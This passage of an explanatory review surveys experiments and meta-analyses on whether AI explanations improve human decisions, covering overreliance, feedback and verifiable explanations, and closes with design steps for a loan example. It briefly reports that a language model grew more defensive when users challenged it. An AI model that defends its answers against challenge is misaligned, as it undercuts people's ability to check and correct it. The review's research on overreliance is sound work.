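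The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the people with high incomes with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the graph for age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about it. One wrote that the explanation clearly showed the effect of being 38 and that it made sense, but admitted not knowing why. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems that the researchers asked about, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

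Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same models and charts. Half saw normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The survey had several findings:

- People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and with less mental effort.
- Rearranged names made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it.
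- About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for readiness to deploy.
- Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in the charts for single predictions represented, and more than half did not understand them at all.

Some participants said they trusted the tools because the tools were popular and publicly available. More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

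The additive model's advantage modestly supports readable models, though co-author Caruana helped develop the method behind it. The survey also showed participants the results of common commands instead of letting them explore the data, so it may understate what a data scientist could find in an afternoon. It still shows how easily an expert can accept a chart without understanding it. In LIME's 2016 husky experiment, by contrast, most students spotted the snow, but people can recognize snow without training.

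### Clinicians and other professionals

Doctors know far more about medicine than online participants know about apartment prices, so they should be better at recognising a bad reason. The largest clinical experiment described here, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

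Clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions. Three sets of predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. The table shows how far accuracy moved from 73.0%, in percentage points:

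| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was far greater than the benefit from the ordinary one, and explanations did not reliably reduce that harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians therefore had a visible reason to reject the advice.

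The estimated benefit of explanations with the biased model was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment can't rule out a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. American regulators had recently called for explanations as a way to limit the effect of model errors. These results suggest that a hospital would be unwise to depend on explanations for that purpose.

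Smaller medical studies also found that most of the effect came from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

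*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* looked at doses rather than diagnoses. 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for a series of patients on a screen. Suggestions from an AI system changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation, in the form of a simple list of important features, did not increase the effect. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were not the ones whose prescriptions the explanations had influenced. The experiment measured influence on prescriptions, and a dose closer to the AI's suggestion could be better or worse for the patient.

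*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice that participants saw was correct. Anyone who accepted more of it would have become more accurate, as with the fake hotel reviews. The study acknowledges this and calls for tests that include the system's errors.

None of these four medical experiments tested explanations during actual patient care. A clinician on a ward can order another test or ask a colleague, but also has less time and faces more serious consequences for mistakes. The MIT Solve experiment with written rationales, described earlier, was closer to real work because its screeners judged real competition entries. There too, explanations brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

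### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which calculate an average effect and give more weight to more precise results. To combine a test on beer reviews with one on X-rays, they need a common unit. Both of the meta-analyses below use a standardised difference called Hedges' $g$, which is approximately

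$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. On the beer reviews, LIME's highlights lowered average accuracy by about one point and scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so $g$ was about −0.2.

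*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. People given predictions with explanations did much better than people without help, but only very slightly better than people given predictions alone. The last column converts the results into percentage points of accuracy, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical for a test of 20 yes/no decisions on which people are right about three quarters of the time.

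| Predictions with explanations, compared with | $g$ | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Predictions alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Predictions alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Predictions alone, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Predictions alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 |

These results mean that, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without help about 64 times in 100. The person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who had only the predictions between 52 and 53 times in 100.

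Only the comparison with predictions alone isolates the effect of the explanations. Across all studies, the 95% confidence interval for this effect is 0.01 to 0.16, which barely excludes zero.

Haag rated the risk of bias by checking, for example, whether a study had assigned people to groups properly, dropped participants afterwards or reported its results selectively. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger benefits. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and the interval includes zero. The true average benefit is therefore probably smaller than 0.09 and may be zero.

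Some studies compared explanations with a bare prediction, and others with a prediction and a confidence score. Haag had to treat both as "predictions alone" to have enough data. The average therefore doesn't show how much an explanation adds for someone who already has a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues' experiment made that comparison.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. These results can't show that the three types are equally good, because the interval for counterfactuals is wide, running from −0.26 to 0.21. But they give a developer little reason to expect that switching types will solve the problem.

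Most results were fairly close together, rather than split between large benefits in some settings and large losses in others, which could also average near zero. Chance could not account for about half of the variation between results, and nearly all of that excess came from five unusual comparisons. When Haag removed them, the share of variation beyond chance fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10.

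### Teams that do worse than their better member

Haag's comparison shows whether explanations help people who use a model, but not whether they should use it at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) addressed that question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

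People did better with AI than without it, by an average $g$ of 0.64. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average $g$ of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a loss of about 2.3 points. Results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

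Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can identify most birds will often notice a wrong label, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for judging the AI's answer. This also helps to reconcile the negative average with the results of Bansal and colleagues, who chose questions on which neither people nor the model was far ahead and found that the two always did better together. Many models have become more accurate since 2023, so the AI is probably the better of the two more often now than in these experiments.

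Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well the combinations did. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares experiments that included explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks and participants. Haag used experiments that each had their own comparison group. But the two analyses agree, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on dividing the work so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments had tried assigning separate parts of a task in advance.

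### What accuracy on short tasks leaves out

Most of this evidence concerns how often people choose the right answer from a short list. Accuracy usually counts all mistakes equally, but in a hospital or a bail court a few rare mistakes can matter more than all the others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth involving a person who catches those mistakes, even if average accuracy falls slightly. An explanation that helped people catch only the most dangerous errors could be valuable and still have almost no effect on $g$.

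Explanations may also save time. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and some said that the highlights let them read faster. Explanations that helped a lender's staff process applications more quickly with the same accuracy would be worth having. Haag's analysis doesn't include speed, mental effort or what people learn over months of using a system. It also leaves out decisions on a continuous scale, such as a price or a drug dose.

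These tests also don't measure uses of explanation in which nobody is accepting or rejecting a prediction. A developer may need to find only one fault, like the asthma pattern, before a hospital uses the model on thousands of patients. A refused applicant may use an explanation to find an error in her records. Neither is trying to classify cases more accurately, so an explanation that served their purposes perfectly could still show no benefit in either meta-analysis.

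## Designing explanations that people can check and learn from

Researchers have offered several reasons why explanations add so little to people's accuracy, and each leads to a different design. Fok and Weld (2022) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them verify the model's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model reached it.

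### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system only reports that it has found a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Suppose the system finds a valid route through 70% of mazes, and she can solve 80% alone. If she notices every crossed wall and solves 80% of the mazes the system got wrong, the two together will solve 94%, even though the system solves fewer mazes than she does.

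Highlighted words don't make a classifier's answer quicker to check. If a classifier rates a film review as negative and highlights "dreadful", the reader learns which word influenced the rating. She must still read the review to find out whether the critic wrote "dreadful" or "anything but dreadful", which means doing the classifier's task herself.

Fok and Weld list 29 published results on explanations and decisions. In eight of them, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In three of those eight, they also did so when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The other five used explanations that people could check, such as a route through a maze or a passage from a trusted source that answered a factual question. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but they devised it to explain results that were already public, so this is weaker support than a successful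 prediction would be.

An explanation's fidelity to the model may hardly matter when people use the explanation to check an answer. A passage that proves the answer is useful even if the model never relied on it. Fidelity still matters to someone refused a loan, who needs the lender's real reasons.

Many decisions also can't be verified as correct when they are made. No explanation can confirm to a loan officer that an applicant will repay over the next five years. She can only check the facts that went into the score, for example by comparing the recorded income with a payslip.

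### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right. A rough version of the idea is that checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,q\,b > c$$

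Here $p$ is how often the model is right, $q$ is the chance that a check turns a wrong answer into a right one, $b$ is the reward for a right answer, and $c$ is the cost of the effort of checking. Suppose a check always corrects a wrong answer and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents on average if the model is right 80% of the time, but only half a cent if it is right 99% of the time. As models improve, explanations have to become much easier to check, or people will sensibly stop checking them.

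Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right on 80% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not clearly in smaller ones |
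| Form of the explanation | People accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted route |
| Visibility of the error | When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version |
| Reward for a right answer | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions for 50 cents a maze than for one cent |
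| Price of the explanation | People gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions |

Written directions did no better than no explanation. In the largest mazes, highlighted routes also made people more accurate overall, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to find. But the researchers built the routes so that every wrong suggestion contained a visible error. With LIME and SHAP, a wrong prediction may come with an explanation that contains no visible error, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that users can't necessarily tell from explanations like SHAP's whether a prediction is correct.

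The evidence on rewards is also mixed. People in Johnson's small experiment accepted more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. The experiment changed both the pay and the story, so it doesn't refute the account, but it is a reason not to count on high stakes to make people careful.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to explain why explanations failed in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Judging whether a review is positive or negative is so easy that an explanation saves little work, while checking an argument about a logic question may take as much effort as answering the question. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

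### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom evaluate individual explanations, and instead decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence. Their remedy, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*, comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression.

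In the experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

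| Found the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, though they still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of good advice. The figures imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. Forcing is therefore most useful where missing one of the AI's errors does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

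Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they also rated them slightly lower on trust and liking, but these differences could have arisen by chance. The clearer pattern was that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, or how much people enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, both the high and low halves of the sample got much better at finding the ingredient. But on the complete task for those meals, which included choosing the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. A design that demands more thought may therefore widen the gap between users.

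Making people decide first also doesn't ensure that they read the explanation afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion (usually with an explanation), and chose again. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before their final choice.

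People who didn't read as far as the hidden instruction weren't necessarily lazy. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Over the whole experiment, their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, almost level with the AI's 73%. They spent about twice as long on a suggestion when the AI disagreed with them. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that people treat disagreement as the signal to look closer, which they won't get when they and the model make the same mistake.

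### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem is the recommendation itself. People tend to fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it, and an explanation that defends it makes this worse. He proposes that a system instead narrow down the options and give evidence for and against whichever one the person is considering.

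In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights the three most likely without ranking them. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's location, colour and scarring as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

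Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system. It measures how strongly a fact $x$ supports a hypothesis $h$ by its *weight of evidence*:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that half of the borrowers who repay have a high income, compared with a quarter of those who default. A high income then has a weight of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in favour of repayment. If 40% of those who repay have a short credit history, compared with 80% of those who default, a short history has a weight of −0.69. For an applicant with both, the weights add up to zero. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has just moved from abroad can disregard the short history, which leaves only the high income, in favour of repayment. She would find this correction harder to make if the system gave her only a recommendation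 to refuse. But adding the weights treats the facts as independent, so such a system would miss an interaction like the one in the loan model.

Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices but no recommendation. The third group made the most accurate decisions. Compared with the group that saw recommendations, its members followed the AI less often when the AI was wrong, but also made slightly less use of it when it was right.

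A later study, however, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found that evidence for and against the options did not improve people's decisions, and that participants engaged with it only superficially. Miller had anticipated this, acknowledging that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions when the decision-maker is accountable and has time. These results don't rule out a benefit for such decisions, because they come from members of the public estimating prices.

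### Explanations with feedback

Participants in most experiments never find out whether the advice was right, so they can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of feedback makes the results look worse than they need to. They checked which of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

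The table shows how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone, in experiments that included explanations.

| | Number of results | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference between the rows is large, at about 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

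That conclusion goes further than the data. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that people were better at. Berger and colleagues controlled for the factors in the original analysis one at a time, and the results kept the same direction. They still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

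Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review in their review tasks, which makes those tasks a useful check. The teams outperformed both members, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but explanations brought no significant gain over the confidence score. An experiment like this still contributes to the positive average for explanations with feedback, because that average compares teams with their better member and doesn't measure what the explanations added.

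Feedback may still have taught those participants only how far to trust the model overall, which is a different skill from recognizing a bad explanation. To test whether people learn the latter, an experiment would have to assign explanations and feedback separately and check whether feedback helps people more when they also have explanations.

Even if such an experiment succeeds, feedback is often hard to provide at work. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. The lender could let her practise on old loans with known outcomes, but these would include only applicants it approved.

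### Splitting up the advice or the task

Two experiments from 2026 gave people smaller pieces of an AI's output to judge. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate ones. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the separate assessments conflicted.

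Conflict had almost no effect, but agreement made people more trusting:

| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree, only combined advice shown | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agree, all three shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflict, only combined advice shown | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments conflict, all three shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be correct, but people treated it as confirmation. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

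Written explanations increased accuracy by about three percentage points, again mostly because people accepted more of the correct advice. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the one that had separate assessments and explanations. People's ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by $d'$, barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38. Someone who accepted all of the combined advice would have been right 75% of the time.

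In many real systems, a conflict between sources probably makes an error more likely. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to treat a conflict as a warning, because participants received no feedback. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the reliability of the advice.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, split up the task instead. They collected questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model. On the questions used to compare ways of combining the two, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions,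 so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have raised the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points.

The researchers tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had answered wrongly, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not significant. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

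In the other, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones, gave people the ones it was unsure of, and combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and did not improve deception detection. For example, when the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening.

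Each of these figures rests on few questions, since the researchers collected this data on only 191, from eight sources. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's own answers to the smaller questions, so readers can't tell from it whether hiding those answers prevents overreliance. Over the full set of questions, the best combination of people and model was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. The experiment was far too small to confirm a difference of that size.

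Dividing a task seems useful only when the parts are independent and together cover the real question. For example, a lender could reasonably ask an officer to confirm an applicant's employment while a model estimates the risk of default. If a model divides the task itself, it may omit the most important part.

### Letting people ask questions

Weld and Bansal proposed in 2018 that users should be able to question a system until they were satisfied. This is appealing because no short explanation can answer everyone's questions. Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, provide some support for adapting explanations to the user. In a geography-guessing task, the explanation format that helped people work well with an AI depended on traits such as their openness and experience.

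Experiments on interaction have had mixed results. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes. In one, the AI asked users questions to make them reflect on its suggestion, and in another, users entered their own views. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but showing confidence levels did. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Having the AI question the user also reversed Weld and Bansal's idea.

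Two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list involved interactive explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Mishra and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people compared their judgments on separate aspects of a decision with an AI system's and discussed the conflicts with it. They relied on its advice more appropriately than people given conventional explanations. In the studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 described earlier, however, follow-up questions rarely changed people's answers, and a language model's responses became more defensive when people challenged it.

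Some of this disagreement may be due to how the replies are produced. If a loan officer asks what would happen with a longer credit history, the software can change that input and run the model again, and the new score accurately shows how the model responds. But if she asks a language model to justify its recommendation, she gets more argument from the same model she is trying to check. Her satisfaction with an answer is also a poor reason to stop checking, since explanations can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. An interactive system should help the user reach something she can test, such as a record, a source or a rerun of the model.

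### Choosing what to show

The evidence favours starting with the simplest display and adding to it only when a test shows a benefit. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Find out whether each side has something to add.** Collect past cases with known outcomes and compare the model with the people who will use it. If people almost never correct the model's errors, having them review every case is unlikely to improve accuracy, though they may still be needed for appeals or rare, dangerous mistakes. If the model almost never corrects theirs, give no advice.
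2. **Test the confidence score.** Check that the model is right more often when its score is higher. If it is, show the score. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a score like that should stay hidden.
3. **Hold back advice that is likely to do harm.** In the carbohydrate experiment, people did best without the AI on the meals it got wrong. If the score picks out a group of cases where people are more accurate than the model, let them decide those cases without a recommendation.
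4. **Show whatever makes the answer quick to check.** This might be a route, a quotation, a calculation or an original document. It should take less work to check than the task itself.
5. **Consider evidence for and against each option.** This suits important decisions for which the answer can't be checked, the user has time, and she knows things that the model doesn't. The two tests described above disagree, so try it on a small scale first.
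6. **Add an explanation of the model's reasoning only if it earns its place.** It should lead to better decisions than the display from the earlier steps, with separate results for right and wrong advice. If users can practise on cases with known answers, give them that practice before the test.

For the lender, the third step may matter most. The model's data don't show that an applicant has credit records in another country, so its score could be much less reliable for recent arrivals than for other people. If past loans confirm this, the officer should see those applicants' documents without a recommendation. For everyone else, she could see the estimated chance of repayment, along with the recorded income and the date the credit history begins, which she can check against the applicant's papers. Applicants she refuses would still receive the explanation that the law requires.
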